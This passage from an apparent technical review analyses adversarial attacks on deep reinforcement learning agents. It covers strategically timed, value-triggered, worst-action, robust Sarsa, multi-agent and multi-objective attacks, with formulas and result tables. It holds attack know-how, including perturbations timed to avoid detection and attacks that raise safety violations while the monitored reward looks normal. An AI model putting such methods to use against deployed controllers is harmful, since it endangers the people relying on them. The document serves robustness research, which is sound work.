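Lin and colleagues trained DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They attacked each agent with a range of β values and plotted its return against the attack rate that each value produced. The lowest attack rate that reduced the return to its level under the uniform attack averaged 25% of the steps.

The 25% figure is an average for an attacker who has already tried many thresholds, and the rate varies considerably with the task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the timed attack against A3C agents as a baseline for their own attacks. To match the damage of their own attack, it needed 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, or at least six and five steps respectively. These percentages are not directly comparable with the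 25%, which was the rate needed to match a uniform attack.

In most of the five games, the DQN agent was more vulnerable than the A3C agent. Pong was the exception, although Huang and colleagues had found DQN agents especially vulnerable in that game. Since A3C generally plays Atari games better than DQN, Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust.

Later evidence counts against this as a general rule. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared agents trained with four methods on six Atari games in *Minimalistic Attacks*. In Space Invaders, the agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored higher than the DQN agent without an attack, but its score fell faster as the attacker changed more pixels.

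### Confidence is not the same as danger

The timing rule uses the victim's confidence as a sign of how much return a wrong action would lose, but high confidence doesn't always mean a large loss. Suppose the robot that crosses a hall and then a landing has learned to go straight with probability 0.99 in both places. Then c(s) is 0.98 in both, although veering reduces the return by 1 in the hall and by 20 on the landing. The agent is right to be confident in the hall, since going straight is better there too, but an attacker with a limited number of strikes would waste any used there.

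Sun and colleagues observed this in the driving simulator TORCS. In a sample run, c(s) was high between steps 65 and 95, while the car drove along a straight section of road. The agent strongly preferred to steer straight there because this earned more reward, but a brief mistake was unlikely to cause a crash. Their own attack favoured steps 105 to 135, near a corner, where the car was less stable. The strategically timed attack needed about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do as much damage as theirs did in one step.

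Unlike c(s), their attack used a trained model that predicts what happens next and a hand-written measure of danger, in this case the car's distance from the centre of the road. In Pong and Breakout, where a wrong move at the last moment loses the ball, c(s) and their danger measure rose and fell at similar times. So the victim's confidence can be a reasonable guide when a mistake has immediate, irreversible consequences.

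The victim's confidence, c(s), can also be too low in a state where the choice of action matters. If two actions avoid a crash and every other action is fatal, the victim may give each safe action a probability of 0.5, and c(s) then cannot exceed 0.5. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, time their attacks by the victim's estimate of the state's value instead of comparing actions.

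The attack can help a badly trained victim. If the robot has wrongly learned to veer on the landing with probability 0.9, c(s) is 0.8, so the attacker strikes and pushes the robot towards its least preferred action, going straight. The robot then reaches the goal, and the attack has raised its return by 20. Lin and colleagues assume a well-trained agent when they justify the rule, and the attack depends on that assumption for both its timing and its choice of target action.

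Even accurate Q-values don't predict the outcome of an attack with several strikes, because they estimate the victim's return when nobody disturbs it after the first wrong action. An action that looks harmless by its Q-value may lead to a state where the next strike does great damage.

Qiaoben and colleagues use a grid world to show a related limit of timing. In each cell, an attacker with a fixed perturbation method can either leave the victim's move alone or replace it with the one the method produces. If neither move leads towards the cell worth −1, no choice of timing will take the victim there. They class the attack of Lin and colleagues as untargeted, which is inaccurate because it always aims for the victim's least preferred action. The limit still applies, though, because the attacker has only one alternative in each state, and the worst route may require a different one.

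Schedules planned several steps ahead can avoid some of these errors, though the gain depends on the task. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned schedule for jamming a controller's signals was clearly better than a greedy one on a simulated quadrotor, but it used no fewer resources than jamming from the start on a pendulum and a cart-pole.

The rule also needs a list of actions to compare, so it does not apply directly to agents with continuous actions, as Sun and colleagues point out. To test it in TORCS, they had to train a separate agent that chose from a fixed set of steering angles. In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben developed a timed attack for continuous control by training the schedule instead, and reported that it did more damage than attacking at every step.

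### The effect of reward units and temperature

For a DQN victim, c(s) also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task and the best policy unchanged, but it multiplies the differences between Q-values by ten, which changes the softmax probabilities used to compute c(s).

The table applies the rule to the robot with T = 1 and β = 0.3. Only the reward units change from row to row.

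| Rewards multiplied by | Q-value gap in hall | c(hall) | Q-value gap on landing | c(landing) | Where the attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.100 | Nowhere |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.762 | Landing |
| 1 | 1 | 0.462 | 20 | 1.000 | Hall and landing |
| 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 200 | 1.000 | Hall and landing |

One threshold produces three different schedules for the same task. In the last row the softmax has saturated and both values round to 1.000, so the attacker can hardly tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 200. Raising the temperature T to 10 would have the same effect as dividing all rewards by 10, so an attacker could use T to correct for the units, but would have to find a suitable value for each victim.

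Qu and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with a related rule. Instead of c(s), they calculate the entropy of the victim's action probabilities:

ζ = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log m,

where m is the number of actions. Entropy is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the victim is almost certain, so the attacker strikes when ζ is below a threshold. Unlike c(s), it takes every action into account and not just the two extremes.

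In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN agents' scores stayed fairly stable as the threshold rose, until the threshold was close to 1. Qu and colleagues infer that probabilities derived from Q-values behaved differently from those the other agents' networks produced directly, so the same threshold led to far fewer attacked frames for DQN. An agent that seems robust may therefore just have been attacked less often.

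### Choosing the threshold

The original problem limits the number of strikes to Γ, but the attacker sets the threshold β instead. Lin and colleagues note that the two are related but don't give a way to convert one into the other. The number of strikes depends on how often the victim is confident, which varies with the task, the training method and the course of the episode. The attacker could stop after Γ strikes, but might then use them all before the most damaging moment.

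Majadas and colleagues used the same threshold, β = 0.3, for quite different tasks, including a grid world and three control tasks (mountain car, cart-pole and acrobot). They also replaced the Carlini–Wagner search with a random choice from six predefined perturbations, so their experiments test the timing idea but not Lin and colleagues' full attack. The threshold rule has since spread beyond observation attacks. In *Baiting AI* (2026), an attacker uses it to decide when to delay data packets in an industrial system, with the threshold set to keep interventions infrequent enough to avoid detection.

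One way to adapt the threshold is to calculate it from the victim's behaviour. In some experiments, Qu and colleagues set it to the average entropy over all frames. This adjusts for differences between victims but does not fix the attack rate exactly, because a successful attack changes which states the victim visits next.

Strikes can also shorten the episode. In Breakout, attacking fewer than 50 frames considerably reduced the total number of frames because the agent lost lives sooner. The attack rate is the share of an episode's frames that are attacked, so an attack that ends the game quickly may have a higher rate than a weaker attack with the same number of strikes. It helps to report both the rate and the number of strikes.

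With a well-chosen threshold, an attacker can sharply lower an agent's score by striking very few frames. Qu and colleagues changed a single pixel in an average of six Breakout frames out of about 535, or roughly 1%, and the DQN agent's score fell from 224 to 13.7. The attacker didn't need access to the network's parameters. It submitted inputs, read the action probabilities, and found each pixel by trial and error, using up to 400 queries. A PPO agent's score also dropped sharply, after 27 attacked frames.

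### Timing sensor noise in robot navigation

The attacks so far require precise control over pixel values. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether timing also works with disturbances that an attacker might cause from outside. They cite earlier work in which researchers interfered with the radars, ultrasonic sensors and cameras of a Tesla Model S. Their experiments used three kinds of disturbance:

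- a pulse that sets the whole observation to zero
- a Gaussian filter that blurs together readings from several sensors
- an FGSM perturbation with an l-infinity limit of 0.3.

FGSM fits the physical scenario less well than the others, because the attacker needs the victim's network to calculate the perturbation. A limit of 0.3 is also very large compared with the limits in the Atari experiments.

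Yang and colleagues tested two new ways of choosing the steps to attack. Their white-box method extends c(s) to take earlier steps into account. The attacker keeps a weight for each action, initially equal for all actions. At each step, the attacker multiplies each weight by exp(−Q) and scales the results into shares that add up to 1, so actions with low Q-values get large shares. If the largest share exceeds the smallest by more than β, the attacker strikes. The attacker then updates the weights so that actions with persistently low Q-values count for more at later steps.

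This procedure comes from the weighted majority algorithm, a method for learning which of several advisers to trust. Yang and colleagues give a bound on its regret, which is how far its total score can fall behind that of the best single action. The bound does not apply to the return the victim loses, so it does not show that the attacker picks the most damaging steps.

The black-box method trains a separate agent to choose which steps to attack. This agent observes the states, the victim's actions and the rewards, but not the victim's network. Its reward is the negative absolute value of the environment's reward. During training, the attacker tries many random variations of the timing policy and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

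The three tasks were a robot arm that follows a moving target position, a vehicle that collects yellow bananas and avoids blue ones, and a simulated Donkey Car, a small self-driving car that steers by camera. The random schedule struck at most 40 times per episode, and the method of Lin and colleagues used β = 0.3. Each figure under attack is an average over ten runs with each type of noise:

| Task and victim | No attack | Random timing | Lin and colleagues | Weighted majority | Black-box |
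|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Donkey Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Donkey Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weighted majority method did the most damage in all six cases, although its lead on the DQN robot arm was within the variation between runs. The black-box method roughly matched that of Lin and colleagues without access to the network. It fell furthest behind the weighted majority method on the DQN banana collector, perhaps partly because of its reward. If the negative absolute value is computed at each step, it is −1 for both yellow and blue bananas. The attacker would then learn to keep the victim away from all bananas, although steering it into blue ones would do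 more harm.

All three methods did far more damage than random timing, but not necessarily because they chose better moments. Yang and colleagues capped the random schedule at 40 strikes and did not report how often the others struck. The weighted majority method could strike very often in a long episode. If one action has lower Q-values throughout, its weight keeps growing until its share is close to 1, and the gap then exceeds β at almost every step. A fair test of timing would give every schedule the same number of strikes and the same noise. The averages also combine all three types of noise, so they do not show how much of the damage an attacker could do with a jamming device alone.

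## Q-value attacks, which use the victim's own value estimates

The name "Q-value attack" covers two methods that an attacker can use independently. In a value-triggered attack, the attacker perturbs an observation only when the victim's value estimates are high. In a worst-action attack, the attacker uses the estimates to choose the perturbation, and looks for one that makes the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value.

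### Striking when the victim expects a high return

Kos and Song proposed the value-triggered attack. The attacker computes the victim's value estimate, V(s), from the unaltered frame and attacks only if V(s) is above a threshold, which they set to 1.4. They reasoned that V(s) is high when the agent is about to earn a reward, so a disturbance then should do the most harm.

They tested the idea on an A3C agent that played Pong from a single greyscale frame of 42 by 42 pixels. All the perturbations came from FGSM, and only the schedule changed:

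| Schedule | Frames perturbed | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for every frame | All | The agent fails |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, none in between | About 125 per episode | Weak |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, reused in between | All | As strong as a new one for every frame |
| New perturbation whenever V(s) is above 1.4 | About 120 per episode | Strong |

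The value-triggered attack did far more harm than the blind attack with almost the same number of perturbations, so the difference came from the timing. This comparison isolates the effect of timing better than many later tests, which compared schedules with different numbers of perturbations. It still covers only one game, one agent type and one threshold, and Kos and Song plot the scores without giving averages.

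Reusing each perturbation for ten frames cut gradient calculations by 90% without weakening the attack, though every frame was still perturbed. The blind attack calculated a new perturbation each time but failed, perhaps because the nine clean frames between perturbations gave the agent time to move its paddle back.

The size of these perturbations is uncertain because the text gives ε as 0.001 for all the schedules, but the graphs are labelled 0.005. Either value is small compared with the random noise the agent could tolerate. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, and only noise of 0.05 or more severely degraded play.

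### A high value does not mean that much is at stake

Majadas and colleagues use the same trigger but replace V(s) with the largest Q-value. A DQN does not estimate V(s) separately, but in principle V(s) equals the largest Q-value for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

When the robot crosses a hall and then a landing, a wrong move loses 20 times as much reward on the landing. With γ = 1, however, V is 10 in both places, so no threshold can separate them. With γ = 0.9, V is 9 in the hall and 10 on the landing, so a threshold between 9 and 10 would select only the landing. The trigger therefore depends on discounting to make V higher near a reward. Even then, V measures the return the victim expects, not how much of it a wrong action would lose.

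The strategically timed attack compares actions instead, through the preference c(s). The two rules can disagree completely. The table applies both to three invented states with three actions each, using the thresholds of Majadas and colleagues (1.4 for the largest Q-value and 0.3 for c) and a softmax temperature of 1:

| Q-values | Largest Q | c(s) | Return lost by the worst action | Value trigger | Timed attack |
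|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.9, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.37 | 1.5 | Strikes | Strikes |
| (10.0, 9.9, 9.8) | 10.0 | 0.07 | 0.2 | Strikes | Waits |
| (0.9, 0.1, −2.0) | 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.9 | Waits | Strikes |

In the second state, every action leads to a high return, so the value trigger wastes an attack. In the third, the victim's value estimate is low, but one of its actions would greatly reduce its return. The value trigger doesn't attack there, although an attack would do more harm than in either of the other two states.

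The value trigger depends on the level of the rewards as well as their units. Adding 8 to every Q-value in a state leaves c(s) unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences, but it can push the largest Q-value over the threshold. A threshold chosen for Pong may therefore work differently in another task. The usual version of cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, gives a reward of 1 for each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, balancing for another 300 steps is worth about 95, and two more steps are worth 1.99. A threshold of 1.4 would trigger a strike at almost every step, which amounts to a uniform attack.

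In the usual version of mountain car, by contrast, the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Accurate Q-values are then always negative, so the attacker would never strike. Majadas and colleagues used a threshold of 1.4 in both tasks and recorded attacks in mountain car, so either their rewards differed from these or the network's estimates were inaccurate. They describe the attack as striking mainly near the goal, late in the episode, which fits a task with a discounted reward at the end, such as their grid world.

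### Searching for the worst action

A well-timed attack can still do little harm. In the first state of the table, an attacker who only pushes the victim off its preferred action may make it take the second-best action, which loses 0.1 in value, instead of the worst, which loses 1.5. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the victim more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value in its current state.

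Their simplest version needs no gradients:

1. The attacker notes which action the victim would choose in the true state s, and its Q-value.
2. The attacker draws a small random perturbation and adds it to s.
3. The attacker works out which action, a′, the victim would choose on receiving the result.
4. The attacker looks up Q(s, a′), the value of that action in the true state.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, the attacker uses the perturbation with the lowest Q(s, a′).

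Step 4 matters most because the victim chooses its action from the false observation, but the action takes effect in the real environment. The attacker therefore has to judge the action by its effect there. The check also shows when none of the samples would lead to a worse action, so the attacker can leave the observation alone instead of risking detection needlessly.

A second version replaces the random directions with a gradient. The attacker turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and minimizes

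J = −log π(a_w|s),

where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value. This is the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on a_w. The attacker computes the gradient once, scales it to length 1 and tries several random step lengths along it. The same check as before then selects the most harmful result.

Huang and colleagues' loss, −log π(a*|s), uses the victim's best action a* instead, and the attacker maximizes it. The two losses can pull in quite different directions. For Q-values of (2.0, 1.9, 0.5), the softmax probabilities are 0.470, 0.425 and 0.105, and the gradients push the three Q-values as follows:

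| Loss | Best action | Second-best action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | −0.530 | +0.425 | +0.105 |
| Pattanaik and colleagues | −0.470 | −0.425 | +0.895 |

Huang and colleagues' loss pushes four times as hard towards the second-best action as towards the worst, whereas Pattanaik and colleagues' loss pushes both of the better actions down. In Pong, this difference can determine whether an attack has any effect. Kos and Song note that their agent had six actions but only three distinct effects (up, down and no movement), so an attacker who only changes the action may replace it with another that has the same effect.

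Against a DQN victim, the strategically timed attack and the Q-value attack have the same target, since the agent's least preferred action is the one with the lowest Q-value. The targets can differ for an agent that learns a policy directly, because the action it is least likely to take may not be the one with the lowest estimated value.

### Results on cart-pole and mountain car

Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents trained with double DQN, which uses a second network to reduce DQN's overestimation of values. On both cart-pole and mountain car, the gradient version did the most damage, followed by random sampling. Both did more damage than Huang and colleagues' attack, and more than a version that followed the gradient for several steps and used the final point without checking it. The paper plots the results as curves, with the return scaled so that 1 means no attack.

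Pattanaik and colleagues credit their loss function for the attack's advantage, but it cannot explain the advantage on cart-pole. The agent has only two actions, left and right, and their probabilities add up to 1. Lowering the probability of the better action therefore raises that of the worse one by the same amount, so both losses give the same direction. The advantage most likely comes from trying several candidates and keeping the most harmful. The poor results of the gradient version without this check support that explanation.

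Random sampling probably did well because the observations have so few features. Cart-pole has four and mountain car has two, so a modest number of samples covers most directions. Random sampling would work far less well on Atari images, which have thousands of features.

The same attacks did less harm to agents that estimated Q-values with radial basis functions, which blend smoothly between a set of reference points. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more vulnerable because they consist of many linear pieces with abrupt changes between them. Kos and Song's experiment is consistent with this. They plotted the agent's chosen action for slightly altered versions of one Pong frame, and the plot was a patchwork even after they merged duplicate actions.

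### What the theorem proves

Pattanaik and colleagues state as a theorem that minimizing their loss J leads to the optimal attack. Their proof is that J equals −log π(a_w|s) and the logarithm is increasing, so the perturbation that minimizes J also maximizes the probability of a_w. This is correct, but the attack is optimal only under their own definition of an attack.

A gradient step may not find that perturbation, because the network's loss surface is curved and the worst action may be out of reach within the budget. An attacker can also improve J without changing the victim's action. Suppose a perturbation shifts the Q-values from (2.0, 1.9, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.4, 1.3). The probability of the worst action rises from 0.10 to 0.30, but a DQN agent still takes the first action and loses nothing. If the perturbation had only lowered the first Q-value to 1.8, the agent would have switched to the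 second action and lost 0.1.

Nor does the worst action at each step always minimize the return, because Q-values leave later strikes out of account. Suppose a robot in a corridor has three choices:

- Walking to the exit earns 10.
- Scraping along the wall on the way to the exit earns 9.
- Stepping onto a balcony, walking back and then leaving earns 9.5.

Scraping the wall has the lowest Q-value, so the worst-action attack forces the robot to do that, and the return is 9. An attacker who can strike again on the balcony would do better to send the robot there first and then over the edge, for a return of −10. Attackers that plan ahead look for such sequences.

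The definition also assumes that the victim's Q-values are close to the true ones. Pattanaik and colleagues acknowledge that theory guarantees this for Q-values stored in a table after unlimited training, but not for neural networks in general.

### Agents with continuous actions

A robot that sets the torque of its joints has no list of actions to rank. Methods such as DDPG train two networks for these tasks: an actor, π, which turns an observation into an action, and a critic, which estimates Q(s, a). The attacker can pass the critic's gradient back through the actor to the observation, to find the δ that minimizes

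Q(s, π(s + δ)).

The gradient should be computed with the true state s as the critic's input and the altered observation as the actor's input only. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed that Pattanaik and colleagues had used the altered observation for both. That gradient favours observations that look bad to the critic, even if they don't cause a bad action. For example, if a robot on a level floor receives an image of a staircase edge, the critic's estimate may drop sharply, but the robot may just step back, which does no harm there. Pattanaik and colleagues' final check used the true state, so it corrected part of the error. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack worked better with the corrected gradient.

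The corrected form is still used in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where a one-step version with an l2 limit is the main attack for testing and retraining agents.

These attacks need a critic, which causes three difficulties. The critic may be inaccurate, in which case its gradient points in the wrong direction. The agent uses the critic only during training, so a deployed system may not include it. Some methods, including PPO and TRPO, learn V(s) instead of Q(s, a). An attacker can look for an observation that lowers V, but this repeats the error that Zhang and colleagues corrected, because V estimates the value of the false state.

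### The robust Sarsa attack, in which the attacker learns the values

Zhang and colleagues avoid these difficulties by training a new critic for the attack. Sarsa is an established method for learning the Q-values of a fixed policy, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action that it learns from. The attacker runs the victim, records such sequences and trains a network to minimize

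L = Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum is the usual Sarsa error, which is small when each Q-value matches the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the next state and action. The second sum is a penalty, with strength set by the constant λ, that discourages the network from giving very different values to nearly identical actions. For each recorded action a, the maximum is over all actions â close to a, for example within 0.05 when actions range from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, the critic may contain sharp dips that reflect no real loss of return, and the attacker's gradient would lead to them.

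Once the critic is ready, the attacker uses it to minimize Q(s, π(s + δ)) as before. The attacker no longer needs the victim's critic. It still needs the victim's policy network to calculate the gradient, and time to watch the victim and record its rewards.

The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes on simulated robots, with an l-infinity limit on the change to each observation. "Victim's critic" means V for PPO agents and Q for DDPG agents. The last column shows the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, also by Zhang and colleagues, which ignores value estimates and moves the victim's action as far as possible from the original.

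| Task and victim | No attack | Victim's critic | Sarsa without penalty | Robust Sarsa | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,757 | 779 | 1,505 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 2,225 | 914 | 4,469 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 5,495 | 716 | 1,036 | 1,140 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 | 187 | 700 | 336 | 180 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 | 2,504 | 1,362 | 606 | 2,745 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 |
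| Reacher, DDPG | −4.4 | −24.4 | −24.1 | −21.7 | −27.7 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 | 1,301 | 951 | 959 | 1,564 |

Lowering V barely affected the PPO agent on Walker2d, and the agent on Humanoid scored slightly higher under this attack. Robust Sarsa cut both returns by about 80%. An attack's effect can depend heavily on the critic it uses. On the inverted pendulum, three of the attacks had no effect, while robust Sarsa reduced the return from 1,000 to 92.

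On Ant and Reacher, however, attacks using the victim's own critic did more damage than Robust Sarsa, and MAD, which uses no value estimate, did slightly more still. The penalty clearly strengthened the attack in five of the eight cases, made almost no difference on Walker2d with DDPG, and weakened it on Humanoid and Reacher.

The comparison also somewhat favours robust Sarsa, because Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of λ and kept the result with the lowest return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports trying 30 different settings per agent. This is sensible for a developer who wants to know how badly an agent can fail, but a real attacker would need to test the settings against the victim many times to choose among them.

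The budgets, measured in standard deviations of each feature in normal operation, also varied between tasks, from 0.05 on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher. For the PPO agent on Hopper, the paper gives the budget as 0.075 in one place and 0.05 in another, so the figure for Sarsa without the penalty may not be directly comparable with the rest of its row.

### Reward and cost critics in teams of agents

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning train one critic for the reward and another for the safety cost. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) use these critics to attack teams of cooperating agents. The attacker alters the observations of a few randomly chosen members to make the team break its safety rules without an obvious drop in reward.

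The difficulty is that the other members may compensate. If an attack makes one car swerve, the cars around it can brake. Zhu and colleagues' MinMax attack allows for this in two stages:

1. The attacker searches for the joint action of the compromised agents that gives the highest critic estimate, assuming that the other agents respond, within set limits, in the way that lowers it most.
2. The attacker finds a perturbation for each compromised agent that brings its action as close as possible to the chosen one, within the budget ε.

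One variant, MinMax-C, maximizes the estimated safety cost. The other, MinMax-R, maximizes the estimated reward, which is the opposite of what Pattanaik and colleagues' attacker does. MinMax-R can still cause harm because a safe agent often gives up reward to stay within its safety limits, and steering the agent back towards the reward can push it past those limits.

Zhu and colleagues tested both on a simulated robotic hand that six agents control jointly. The table shows the safety cost per episode, with the reward in brackets, when the attacker altered the observations of three agents by up to 0.06 per feature. MC is an earlier attack that also maximizes the estimated cost but does not account for how the other agents respond.

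| Victim's training method | No attack | Random noise | MC | MinMax-C | MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 (526) | 128.8 (497) | 122.6 (528) | 129.8 (538) | 122.5 (567) |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 (619) | 0.0 (597) | 18.6 (624) | 21.4 (627) | 12.9 (653) |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 (633) | 8.1 (610) | 20.8 (630) | 26.3 (635) | 23.6 (661) |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 (543) | 46.9 (502) | 42.2 (547) | 46.8 (552) | 50.1 (586) |

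The two variants raised both the safety cost and the reward for all four teams, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have seen an improvement. Their advantage over simpler attacks is less certain. Random noise caused about as much safety cost as MinMax-C for MACPO and HASAC-Lag, though it also lowered the reward. MinMax-C beat MC throughout, but by less than the variation between episodes. For MAPPO-Lag, the safety costs were 21.4 ± 9.6 with MinMax-C and 18.6 ± 9.3 with MC.

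Fan and colleagues caution that total safety cost depends on how long the episode lasts as well as how often the agent breaks a rule, so an attack that ends the episode early can have a low total and still be more damaging. The steady rewards on the robotic hand suggest that early endings were not a major factor there.

The better critic for the attacker depends on the task. On a simulated running robot controlled by six agents, MinMax-R caused the highest safety cost for all four training methods. Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the cost that an attack can add at a single step. This limit is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of compromised agents, but actual costs may not grow at that rate. In the experiments, a larger ε did not always do more harm, and with two or three compromised agents the attack was strongest at an ε of about 0.06.

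The attacker needs access to the policies, the critics and the state of the whole system. Each attacked step took about 0.6 seconds to compute, far longer than the time between commands in most robot controllers.

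## The multi-objective attack, which trades damage against cost

The uniform, strategically timed and Q-value attacks each follow a fixed rule. *Learning adversarial attack policies through multi-objective reinforcement learning* (García, Majadas and Fernández, 2020) replaces the rule with a second agent, which learns by trial and error how to attack a particular victim. The attacker's two objectives are to lower the victim's return as much as possible and to keep the cost of the attacks low.

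García and colleagues object that most earlier attacks use a test of success from image classification and so ignore what happens later in the episode. They instead treat the whole series of attacks as one optimization problem.

### The attacker's own decision process

A learning attacker needs its own states, actions and rewards. A simple way to define them is:

- **State:** the true state s of the victim's environment.
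- **Actions:** option 0 leaves the observation alone, and each of the options 1 to m adds a particular perturbation, δ₁ to δₘ.
- **Transitions:** if the attacker picks option i, the victim receives s + δᵢ and takes the action π(s + δᵢ). The environment then moves to s′ with probability T(s, π(s + δᵢ), s′).
- **Rewards:** the attacker receives two numbers at each step. The damage reward is −r, the victim's own reward with its sign reversed. The cost reward is −c(i), where c(0) = 0 and larger perturbations usually cost more.

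The victim has stopped learning, so the attacker can treat the victim's policy as part of the environment. Over an episode, the damage rewards sum to the negative of the victim's return. The return lost to the attack equals this sum plus the victim's usual return, which is constant, so maximizing the damage rewards also maximizes the return lost.

In their later study of detection, Majadas and colleagues defined six perturbations for each task. With the option of waiting, the attacker has seven choices per step, so an episode of 30 steps has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible sequences. The attacker does not have to try them all, because it learns how good each choice is in each state and can reuse what it has learned whenever it meets that state again.

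### An earlier version with a single reward

López Baeza-Rojano (2019) had studied a simpler attack of this kind in an undergraduate thesis supervised by García, *Aplicación de Aprendizaje por Refuerzo Adversario en Juegos de Atari*. The victim was a neural network that played Breakout and Pong. The attacker could either leave a frame alone or blur it slightly with a Gaussian filter.

To keep the learning problem small, López Baeza-Rojano reduced each frame to three facts: which of 9 cells held the paddle, which of 54 cells held the ball, and whether the ball was approaching. That gives 9 × 54 × 2 = 972 states, few enough for the attacker to store its Q-values in a table.

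The attacker earned 10 points if the blur changed the victim's action, lost 1 point if it did not, and received 0 for waiting. If the blur changes the action with probability p, an attack earns 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 on average. An attacker that considers only the current step should therefore attack whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

In Breakout, the learned attack lowered the victim's average score more than blurring every frame did, with fewer attacks. A hand-written rule that blurred only frames in which the ball was near the paddle and approaching it also lowered the score slightly more than blurring every frame, and it cut the number of attacks from about 1,520 to 120 per episode. In Pong, the same kind of rule cut the number of attacks by more than 75%.

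The single reward encourages the attacker to change the agent's actions rather than reduce its return, so it rewards a pointless change while the ball is far away as much as one that makes the agent miss. It also penalizes only failed attacks, which gives the attacker no reason to hold back an attack that would change the action but do no harm. Making the attacker more cautious would require choosing new reward values and training it again.

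### Keeping damage and cost apart

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is a list of two or more numbers, one for each objective. Each policy therefore has an expected return for each objective.

Two such lists cannot always be ranked. One attack policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both damage and cost and better on at least one of them. The Pareto set contains every policy that no other policy dominates, and the Pareto front contains the results of those policies.

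Suppose an attacker has four policies, with damage and cost measured in arbitrary units:

| Policy | Damage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| One weak strike | 5 | 4 |
| Timed strikes | 60 | 10 |
| Constant attack | 80 | 100 |

Each policy does more damage than the one above it but also has a higher cost, so all four are on the Pareto front. A badly timed attack with a damage of 40 and a cost of 30 would not be on the front, because the timed strikes do more damage at a lower cost.

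A constant attack is not always on the front either. In the grid world that Qiaoben and colleagues built, disturbing the victim in every cell could do less harm than disturbing it in only some, so the constant attack would be worse on both objectives.

### Choosing a policy with a weight

The front shows what is possible, but the attacker still has to choose a point on it. Majadas and colleagues use a weight w for this. At w = 0 the attacker cares only about cost, and at w = 1 only about damage. A weighted sum is the simplest score that behaves this way:

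score = w × damage − (1 − w) × cost

For the four policies, it gives:

| w | No attack | One weak strike | Timed strikes | Constant attack | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −3.1 | −3 | −82 | No attack |
| 0.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 4 | −64 | Timed strikes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | −10 | Timed strikes |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.3 | 39 | 26 | Timed strikes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 53 | 62 | Constant attack |

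The timed strikes are better than not attacking when 60w − 10(1 − w) is above 0, which means w is above 1/7, or about 0.14. They beat the constant attack when w is below 9/11, or about 0.82.

An attacker with weight w accepts an extra unit of cost only if it brings more than (1 − w)/w units of damage. This threshold is 4 at w = 0.2 and about 0.43 at w = 0.7. Moving from no attack to timed strikes brings 6 units of damage per unit of cost, which is above both thresholds. Moving from timed strikes to the constant attack brings only 0.22, which is below both.

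Majadas and colleagues tested w = 0.7, which favours damage, and w = 0.2, which favours low cost. In this example, both select the same policy. Changing the weight changes the attack only if a different point on the front is best at the new weight.

The result also depends on the units. If the victim's rewards were ten times larger, the damage figures would be 0, 50, 600 and 800. The timed strikes would then be the best choice only for w between about 0.02 and 0.31, and an attacker with w = 0.7 would attack constantly. The threshold in the strategically timed attack has a similar problem when the victim is a DQN agent. A weight means little unless the attacker first puts damage and cost on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its largest possible value.

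### A policy that no weight selects

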